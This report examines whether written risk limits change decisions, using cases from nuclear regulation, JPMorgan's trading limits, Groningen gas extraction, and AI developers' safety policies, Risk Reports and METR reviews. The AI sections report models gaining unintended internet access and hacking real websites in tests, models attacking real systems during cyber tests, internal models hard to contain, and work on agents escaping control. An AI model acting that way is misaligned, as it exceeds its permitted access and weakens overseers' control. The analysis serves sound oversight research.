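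The NRC staff recommended filters anyway, writing in *Evaluation of Options* that the agency "is not constrained by quantitative cost/benefit calculations". At one plant studied earlier, this type of containment had about a 75% chance of failing once the core was damaged. The calculations also left out accidents involving several reactors at one site, as happened at Fukushima. The usual screening of proposals against the NRC's safety goals could not assess equipment that only improves containment, because such equipment doesn't make core damage less likely.

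The agency's commissioners were skeptical and asked the staff for past cases in which qualitative arguments had prevailed over an unfavorable calculation. In March 2013 they voted 3 to 2 to require better vents but not filters (Society of Environmental Journalists, *N.R.C. Votes for Upgrades to Some Reactor Vents*). A critical press release, Common Dreams' *nuclear regulator majority vote disregards agency staff safety recommendation* (2013), says that only the chair, Allison Macfarlane, supported ordering filters immediately. The better vents had also failed the cost-benefit test, costing $2.0 million for $0.9 million of benefit, so the commissioners overrode the calculation for the cheaper measure but not for the more expensive one.

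The Union of Concerned Scientists' *To Filter or Not to Filter, That is the Question* accuses the commissioners of a similar inconsistency. Commissioner Kristine Svinicki had argued that a plant would need a filter only after an implausibly long chain of failures. Yet she and her colleagues had unanimously ordered more reliable vents in 2012, and the paper says that venting requires an equally long chain of failures with or without a filter. This criticism of the 2012 order is a little unfair, since those vents were meant to help prevent core damage, while a filter matters mainly after core damage has occurred. The criticism is stronger against the 2013 order, which required vents that would still work once the core was damaged.

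The staff then studied filters for two more years and changed their minds. The NRC's *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction* (2015) concludes that filters would reduce the harm from an accident but could not count as a substantial improvement, because the risk was already below the safety goals without them. The risk of a fatal cancer was less than a tenth of the goal. The commissioners voted 3 to 1 against even seeking public comment on the question, according to Markey's office (2015). Enformable's *A Fukushima Lesson Unlearned* (2015) notes that Japan's regulator was meanwhile requiring filters before reactors could restart.

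Between 2012 and 2015 the staff had also lowered their estimate of how often the relevant accidents would damage a core. The change looks suspicious on the third test, but it probably didn't decide the matter, because filters had already failed the cost-benefit test by a factor of ten on the old estimate. The staff also had a good reason for the change, since they had replaced a generic figure with a model of particular accident sequences.

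The safety goals clearly influenced this decision, but they constrained the people who wanted more protection. Once the estimated risk was below the goals, they became an argument against adding more. The goals also covered only deaths. The staff found no risk of early deaths in any accident they analyzed, partly because people nearby would have time to leave, but filters would still have reduced contamination of the land they left behind. An organization that sets a limit on one kind of harm may find it harder to justify preventing another.

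### JPMorgan's trading limits

In 2012 the American bank JPMorgan lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts that work somewhat like insurance against companies defaulting. The losses came from its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the office exceeded its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012.

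One limit applied to value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should stay within on 95% of days. The office could have a value-at-risk of up to $95 million and the whole bank up to $125 million. On January 16 the office's trades pushed both over their limits. What followed took two weeks:

- On January 23, chief executive Jamie Dimon and the bank's chief risk officer approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million. Dimon later told investigators that he could normally make such decisions in "seconds".
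- On January 30, the bank approved a new model for the office. It cut the office's measured value-at-risk from $132 million to $66 million, although the trades were the same.
- Someone recommended lowering the office's limit to $70 million to match the new model, but the bank left it at $95 million.

By the end of March the portfolio's face value had tripled from $51 billion to $157 billion, and the office never exceeded its value-at-risk limit again. In early April the new model calculated the office's value-at-risk as $68 million, while the old model would have calculated $192 million, twice the limit.

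The bank said that it had not changed the model to let traders take more risk, and its analysts believed that the old model overstated the danger. Even if they were right, halving the estimate without lowering the limit let the traders take twice as much risk. The bank's reviewers had found problems with the new model that nobody fixed. It relied on manual data entry and contained calculation errors. The bank abandoned it in May. Emails show that the office wanted lower numbers as well as more accurate ones. In December a manager had estimated that changes to risk models could supply more than half of a $13 billion cut in risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines how much capital a bank must hold.

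This case also contains unusually direct evidence that a limit can work. The trader in charge, Bruno Iksil, later wrote that in January the need to reduce value-at-risk had kept him from taking as large a position as he wanted. The day after the bank approved the new model, he told his supervisor that he had taken that position. The Subcommittee concluded that the bank would have reduced the losses, and perhaps prevented them, if it had made him get back under the original limit.

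The bank left its other limits unchanged but ignored them. By mid-April the office had exceeded its limit on sensitivity to changes in credit prices for 71 days, and the sensitivity was almost twelve times the permitted level. When a colleague raised the breach in February, the head of the office replied that she had "no memory of this limit". That same month, another measure showed that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. Staff dismissed the figure as "garbage", but it was very close to the actual loss.

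An outside body can enforce a limit only if it has the power to act and reads the reports it receives. The bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, could have intervened, and the bank sent it routine reports of the breaches and notice of the new model. But the Subcommittee found no evidence that the regulator analyzed the breaches or asked about them before newspapers exposed the trades in April.

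### Earthquakes at Groningen

Gas extraction at Groningen, in the north of the Netherlands, caused earthquakes that damaged thousands of homes. After a strong earthquake in 2012, the Dutch mining regulator advised cutting production as fast as realistically possible, but production rose in 2013. The government began cutting production in 2014. It adopted a limit on each resident's yearly risk of being killed only in 2015, after analysts had estimated that risk, so the limit fails the first test.

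Production kept falling afterwards, and ministers and the regulator used the limit to discuss how large the cuts should be. They also faced other pressures. In 2017 the country's highest administrative court annulled the minister's production plan because he had not justified it adequately. Another strong earthquake followed in January 2018, and within three months the government decided to close the field, although the regulator had advised only a large cut. The limit may have given residents and judges a standard to hold the minister to, but the earthquakes and the court case would probably have forced some cuts anyway.

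### Was it the limit or something else?

The same problem affects most claims that limits have made an industry safer, because other things usually change at the same time. Limits usually come with inspections, as in the industries that Behrens and Özcan compared, and governments tend to introduce them after an accident. The United States introduced safety rules for federal dams in 1978, after several dams had failed, including the Teton Dam in 1976. If dams became safer after that, the new rules may be the reason, but engineers may also have become more careful because of the failures. Liability can also make an industry safer, since an airline that would face ruinous lawsuits after a crash has a reason to maintain its aircraft whatever limit applies.

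*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that the state randomly chose to inspect with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26% more. Both groups had to follow the same safety rules, so the difference shows what inspection adds to existing rules. However, the study covered ordinary injuries, and an inspector can see a missing guardrail much more easily than a badly estimated chance of catastrophe.

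The closest evidence for banks is *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013), which scored large American banks on how strong and independent their risk managers were. Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it. This fits the JPMorgan case, where risk managers helped the traders argue against the limits. But cautious banks may both hire stronger risk managers and make safer loans, and the score did not measure whether a bank had written down how much risk it would accept. Studies that isolate the effect of a risk-appetite statement or a numerical limit are much harder to find, so there is no reliable figure for how much either reduces risk.

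JPMorgan's investment bank commonly limited how large a position traders could build in the same kinds of derivatives that its Chief Investment Office traded without such limits. The Subcommittee thought position limits could have prevented the office's enormous positions. The comparison is rough because the investment bank, unlike the Chief Investment Office, also used an independent service to price its derivatives.

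Famous cases are a poor guide to how often limits fail. A senior risk manager at JPMorgan told the Subcommittee that, on some occasions when trades broke the bank's overall limit, "people were told to get back under their limit". Those occasions produced no scandal or Senate report. A limit may also stop a project so early that nobody outside the company hears of it. But a limit can also look successful for decades just because nobody comes close to it.

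The cases are better evidence of how limits fail than of how often they fail. One well-documented example of each failure is enough to show that an organization can raise the limit, change the model, ignore the breach or choose a measure that leaves out the harm. To learn how often these failures happen, researchers would have to choose cases without knowing how they ended. They could take every breach that a group of banks reported in one year and count how many led the bank to reduce its risk and how many led it to raise the limit or change the model. Regulators already receive many of the reports that such a study would need.

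## Have stated limits constrained decisions about AI models?

AI companies have added safeguards because their written policies required them. There is much less evidence that a written limit has kept a finished model off the market. Anthropic, which has the longest record, also rewrote some of its limits as its models came close to them. These are the main decisions in date order:

| Date | Decision | Type | Link to a written limit |
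|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic turns on stronger protections against chemical and biological weapons | Safeguards added | The policy required them |
| July 2025 | OpenAI does the same for ChatGPT agent | Safeguards added | The policy required them |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its implied promise to pause | Limit rewritten | The limit itself changed |
| April 2026 | Anthropic keeps Claude Mythos Preview from the general public | Release restricted | The policy had no threshold for cyberattacks |
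| February to July 2026 | Anthropic rewords its thresholds for AI research and novel weapons | Limits rewritten | The limits themselves changed |
| August 2026 | Anthropic says it has no plans to release Model 2 | Release withheld | None; Anthropic says it never meant to release it |
| September 2026 | OpenAI places Astra in its top cybersecurity tier | Safeguards added | The policy required them |
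| November 2026 | Anthropic pauses general release of new advanced models | Releases stopped | Unclear |

None of these limits was a maximum probability of catastrophe. The companies were applying capability thresholds or their executives' judgment.

### The safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. The framework matched capability levels with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left the later ones largely undefined because it did not yet know what protection much stronger models would need.

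In May 2025 Anthropic activated level 3 safeguards for its most capable models, mainly to keep people with fairly modest resources and expertise from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards included filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic took this precaution because its tests could no longer show that the models were under the threshold, although it had not established that they were over it.

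This case does well on two of the four tests of whether a limit had any effect. Anthropic set the requirement before it knew what the models could do, and it says it developed the filters to comply. But the company describes the cost as reasonable, and some of its competitors have since installed similar filters. A limit that leads a company to install affordable filters might still not lead it to give up a model.

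According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the company's models. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated 133 million exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026. A setting meant for internal use had disabled the filters and the logging, so nobody could find a dangerous conversation later without searching the raw transcripts.

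When Anthropic later searched the transcripts using one of its own models, the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and a sample of 30 others and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but says the discovery makes it more likely that other unknown problems of this kind exist. Someone checking the company's compliance from its public documents in January 2026 would have concluded that the safeguards were fully in place.

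### The promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy also implied a far more expensive commitment, which was to pause development and deployment if the company could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

According to GovAI, Anthropic's promise always had an exception. In 2023 the company said it might loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version of the policy made the exception much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if any competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. It would then also invest in making the case for regulation to the US government. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise was unconditional.

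In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed the language that implied a pause. It divided the safeguards into those Anthropic would maintain whatever its competitors did, such as the level 3 protections, and those it recommended to the whole industry. It moved protection against theft of a model by a hostile state into the second group. GovAI points out that Anthropic previously began with strong future safeguards and could weaken them if competitors didn't match them, whereas it now begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

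Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, explained the reasons in a post. One was a collective action problem: if Anthropic stopped alone, less careful companies would take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence others. The other was that the company had a perverse incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

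The company's admission in the second reason means that the old limit put pressure on its estimates as well as its plans, much as JPMorgan's limit did. Removing the penalty makes an honest estimate easier to publish, but the estimate then has less effect on what the company does.

Anthropic (2026) adds that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biological tests, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory trials did not settle the question either, partly because stronger models had arrived by the time they ended. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but few people were persuaded when it was unclear whether a model had crossed one.

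GovAI's researchers disliked the change at first but came to support much of it. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, since a pause would have been a credible alarm and a document that describes a high risk while justifying a release will not get the same reaction. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. Anthropic also left its existing safeguards in place. The researchers also argue that if the obstacle is collective action, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation, and this criticism is hard to answer.

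In an exchange reported in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin accused Anthropic of abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot show that the risk is under control. Amodei defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility.

Whether Anthropic broke its promise depends on what it had promised. By its own account, it restructured the policy before its models reached the higher levels, and so withdrew the promise before it took effect. It could also point to the footnote. But people who trusted the company partly because of the promise, including some who may have taken jobs there, got no benefit from it, because Anthropic withdrew it before it required anything of the company.

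### Thresholds that changed as models approached them

The February version also changed the thresholds for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic had previously used two. A model would cross the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the company would then have to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. A model would cross the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate progress. Version 3.0 kept only the higher threshold, defined as the ability to compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

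By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it hard to say whether its models were below the lower threshold. In a February 11 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it had committed to writing such reports for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments" of whether the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic removed the lower threshold thirteen days later.

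The company appears to do badly on the third test, which is whether an organization changed the limit when the limit constrained it. In its favor, the company wrote the report without waiting for proof that the model had crossed the threshold, and version 3.0 extended the practice by requiring regular Risk Reports. The company must still explain the risk, in a different form, but its duty to show that the risk was acceptable became a recommendation to the industry.

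The later change to the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is harder to defend. The threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers, but it now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's August Risk Report acknowledges that its models may give relevant attackers significant help but concludes that they do not meet the new threshold. The same finding might have put the models over the old threshold.

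The new wording could still be better if a shortage of experts is the main obstacle to such attacks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls this a reasonable main scenario but worries that the company will now overlook other ways a model could help attackers. He no longer takes thresholds literally. He expects the company to change or work around a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it hasn't crossed one. He would prefer that companies honor a threshold even when they think a case shouldn't count, because the purpose of a threshold is to make the decision in advance.

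If Mowshowitz is right, outsiders can learn roughly what a company worries about from its written threshold, but its executives decide what to do using their judgment at the time.

### Models that Anthropic held back

The restriction of Mythos Preview in April 2026 supports that reading. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card, the document that describes its testing, that it had decided against general release because of a large increase in capabilities. Instead, it gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amodei later listed the delay among the company's commercially costly choices for safety.

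But Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks. Earlier versions only listed cyber operations as a capability under assessment, and version 3.0 had removed even that reference six weeks before. One of the company's most expensive acts of restraint is therefore good evidence that its executives will sometimes give up revenue for safety, but not that a written limit made them do it.

Outsiders can learn less from Model 2 about whether limits constrain decisions. Anthropic disclosed in August that it was using this unreleased model heavily for its own coding and research. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it trains many exploratory versions it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 is one of them. On this account, Anthropic had no planned release for a limit to stop.

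Mowshowitz suggests other reasons Anthropic might not release Model 2. It might be too specialized for general use, too dangerous, or too likely to help competitors catch up. Model 2 scored only slightly higher than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general capability index, but it scored 62.8% against Mythos 5's 50.3% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers. Those results would fit a model built for internal use or one that Anthropic had commercial reasons to keep to itself.

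A model used only inside the company can still pose the risk that most concerns researchers who study loss of control, because a model that writes the company's code and helps train its successor can do harm there. Model 2 had not gone through the full set of tests that Anthropic runs before a public release.

Anthropic's pause, announced in November 2026, is the clearest case of a company stopping releases. Its executives may have paused because the company had promised in its policy to delay if it had a clear lead with a model that could automate AI research, or they may have decided independently of the policy. Which explanation is right matters for predicting what they will do next time, when they might lose more by delaying.

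### What "very low" and "low" mean

Since version 3.0, Anthropic has used Risk Reports to explain why it thinks it can continue. They cover models in internal use if those could add significantly to the risk from public ones. GovAI knows of no other leading developer that explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. The conclusions come as verbal ratings:

| Date | Risk | Anthropic's rating |
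|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Automated research | Very low |
| February 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons | Very low, corrected in August to low |
| April 2026 | Misalignment of Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
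| August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low |

Anthropic has not published a probability for any of these ratings. In the April entry, the company thought the risk had risen but still rated it "very low", so a reader can't tell whether the risk had grown by 10% or tenfold.

The August report comes close to calculating the risk from misalignment, which it defines as the total catastrophic harm expected despite safeguards. For each of several kinds of misalignment, it multiplies the chance that the misalignment exists, the harm it would do, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. However, it gives these estimates in words rather than numbers. For example, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that affects much of its behavior without anyone knowing, and "somewhat likely" that safeguards would limit the resulting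 catastrophic harm.

Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 5% and "somewhat likely" to mean that safeguards would prevent 60% of catastrophes. If such misalignment would otherwise always end in catastrophe, the remaining risk is 2%. Another reader takes the same words to mean 0.1% and 90%, which leaves a risk of 0.01%. The two results differ by a factor of 200, and under a limit of 1 in 1,000, only the second reader would release the model. These percentages are invented, but Anthropic's wording is consistent with both sets.

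Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in August after AI models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. It wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it had chosen "low" because it was less certain of them. An instance of Claude that had access to internal messages and reviewed the draft reported that the decision was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides.

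Mowshowitz thinks "low" was the right choice. He notes that Anthropic separately rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, so the overall rating could hardly have been lower. He also doubts that the company would notice a serious problem, because its models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs and hacked real websites in three of them, and nobody noticed until incidents at OpenAI prompted a review.

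The February rating for weapons was wrong for a simpler reason. Anthropic's analysts had not considered the contractor platforms. The correction from "very low" to "low" reflected a gap that already existed at the time of the first rating. This suggests that any of the ratings could be too favorable because of something nobody has thought to examine. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but it came six months after the original rating, and the company had released or shared several new models in the meantime.

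The change from "very low" to "low" did not clearly require anyone to do anything. The policy ties its specific duties to capability thresholds, and a rating matters mainly as part of the argument that the benefits justify the risks. The August report has a section on the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier AI company. Such benefits, including its influence on competitors and governments, depend little on any one model, so the company could use them to justify almost any release. Unless Anthropic says how much risk would outweigh these benefits, readers can't tell whether weighing the two could ever lead it to decide against a release.

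### What METR's reviews found

METR has checked these assessments since the first one. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR (2026) also reviewed the unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, and expected Anthropic to update the public version to match a revised draft.

METR (2026) was much more critical of the February Risk Report, concluding that the section on automated research did not adequately support its rating of "very low". Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, but METR thought this provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. The company had also counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic's argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before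 fully automating it.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. By May it had its own test results, and nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any key field. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed. Its agreement is reassuring about the model, but the procedure is worrying because much of the evidence that justified the rating arrived after Anthropic had released the model. If the model had been more dangerous, the evidence that arrived after release might have shown that the risk was high.

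Two reviews of the August report followed in the fall, on very different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the method that month but affirmed that the risk was low.

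Anthropic had meanwhile agreed to broader access. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that on October 15 the company announced it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors, along with office space and company computers. It also gave up its veto over the publication of their risk analysis.

Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where the missing evidence had affected them. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate here, because a detailed account of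 how to speed up AI research might speed it up elsewhere. Readers now have to take METR's word instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement because METR has less to gain from a favorable answer, but they still can't check the redacted evidence themselves.

Anthropic's August report told the public that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company had set one of its thresholds at a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. The public statement was defensible, but it made the acceleration sound clearly below the threshold when the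 private estimate was very close to it.

Most of METR's team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 would not have surprised them. METR therefore thought it plausible that the models covered by the August report had already crossed the threshold in July, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

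With uncertainty this wide, a company can honestly say that it is above or below the threshold. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who serves as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It would help to decide in advance whether a company should assume it has crossed a threshold when the evidence is unclear. Whether Anthropic had crossed this one mattered less than the word "threshold" suggests. As GovAI describes version 3.0, Anthropic's unilateral commitment at this threshold is to pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap, which Anthropic says "are not hard commitments".

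### What employees believe

Some employees of these companies sound far more worried than the ratings would suggest. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop.

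Hubinger's estimate is consistent with a rating of "low". The August report assesses the models that Anthropic had by July 15, 2026, whereas a forecast for the next decade includes every developer's future models. If the risk of disaster were 1 in 10,000 this year and doubled every year, the total over ten years would be about 10%, and about half of it would come from the final year. For this reason, Mowshowitz would like the reports to project future risk.

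The employees in the Axios story were talking about models that already existed, so timing explains less of that disagreement. Both companies reportedly had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some of these were probably newer than the models covered by the August report. An employee might also think a model unsafe to release because it could cause great damage short of a catastrophe, or might think the risk low only as long as the company restricts access. There would be a real contradiction if Anthropic's next report rated the catastrophic risk from the same models in the same uses "low" and most of the staff who had worked with them disagreed.

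Anthropic could easily detect such a contradiction by running an anonymous survey of the employees who receive each unredacted report, asking what probability they assign to each risk. It could then publish the results beside its official rating. If the two differed, the company's leaders might still be right, but outsiders would learn roughly what "low" means to people who have seen the evidence. If half of those employees put a risk at 3%, Anthropic would find it harder to call that risk "low" in its next report.

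### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and their competitors

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has taken precautions more often than it has refused to release a model. In July 2025 it launched ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as having reached its "High" tier for biological and chemical risk and turned on that tier's safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. That month it also postponed the release of a model whose weights anyone would be able to download, saying that it needed more time for safety tests. It released the model in August after finding that even a version it had deliberately trained to be dangerous did not reach the High tier.

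The postponement lasted weeks and the tests supported release, so nobody learned what OpenAI would have done if the results had been unfavorable. Astra's case is no clearer, because OpenAI was already revising the policy that contained the threshold.

Google DeepMind reported in August 2025 that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model had reached an early-warning level for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It released the model with extra precautions, as happened with Anthropic's level 3 and ChatGPT agent. An early warning is a useful safety margin because it makes the company act before its tests show that a model has crossed the threshold.

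OpenAI and Google DeepMind also allow themselves to do less if their competitors do less. Anthropic's history suggests that a clause like this can matter even if the company never invokes it. In GovAI's account, Anthropic could have kept the pause promise and relied on the exception when the promise became inconvenient. It would then have had a reason to argue that its models added little to the existing risk even when they added a lot. Instead, it rewrote the policy so that most of the stronger safeguards depended openly on what others did. This is more honest than leaving the exception in a footnote, but the result for the public is similar, because Anthropic doesn't have to adopt those safeguards if no competitor does and it has no clear lead.

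Conversely, Anthropic promises in the new policy to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and the cost is comparable. Such a promise becomes more valuable as more companies make it, because one careful company could then raise the standard for all of them. It has no effect if every company waits for another to improve its safeguards first.

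### What would count as proof

Outsiders can already verify some things by comparing successive versions of a policy, which is how GovAI documented the broadening of Anthropic's exception, and by checking when a company releases a model and how it rates the risk. With enough access, a group like METR can also examine several companies at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the danger of AI agents escaping control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR found that, apart from exceptions it noted, the redacted information was not important to the report's conclusions.

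It is harder for outsiders to tell whether a limit changed a decision, because a company that decides to wait rarely publishes the plan it would otherwise have followed. Anthropic says its policy acted as a "forcing function" for better safeguards. This is believable for the biological filters, whose development followed the written requirement, but more evidence would be needed to show that the policy changed a decision about a release.

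Suppose a company publishes a threshold in January. In June, an outside evaluator confirms that a finished model has crossed it and that the company had planned to launch the model in July. The company delays the launch until October, when the required protections are working, without changing the threshold. This case would pass the first three tests and would be better evidence than a dozen statements that the company takes its commitments seriously, especially if a competitor launched a similar model in August and took some of its customers.

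Most of the necessary records probably exist. For its October assessment, METR learned when an unreleased model had become available to most Anthropic employees. If evaluators published that date for every model, perhaps after a delay to protect trade secrets, anyone could see how much time passed before each release. The evaluators could also record the reason for each delay at the time, before anyone knew whether it would make the company look good. Technical problems and shortages of computing power also delay releases, and a company has an incentive to describe those delays afterwards as caution.

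All these policies come closest to failing outright on the fourth test, outside enforcement. California can fine a developer for breaking its own published framework, but developers write and amend those frameworks themselves. Anthropic has published a separate compliance framework to meet its legal obligations. Calvin complains that it is weaker than the main policy and sets no binding rules for the internal use of models. Amodei defends it, too, as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin's description is accurate, Anthropic could use another model like Model 2 throughout the company without breaking any rule in that framework.
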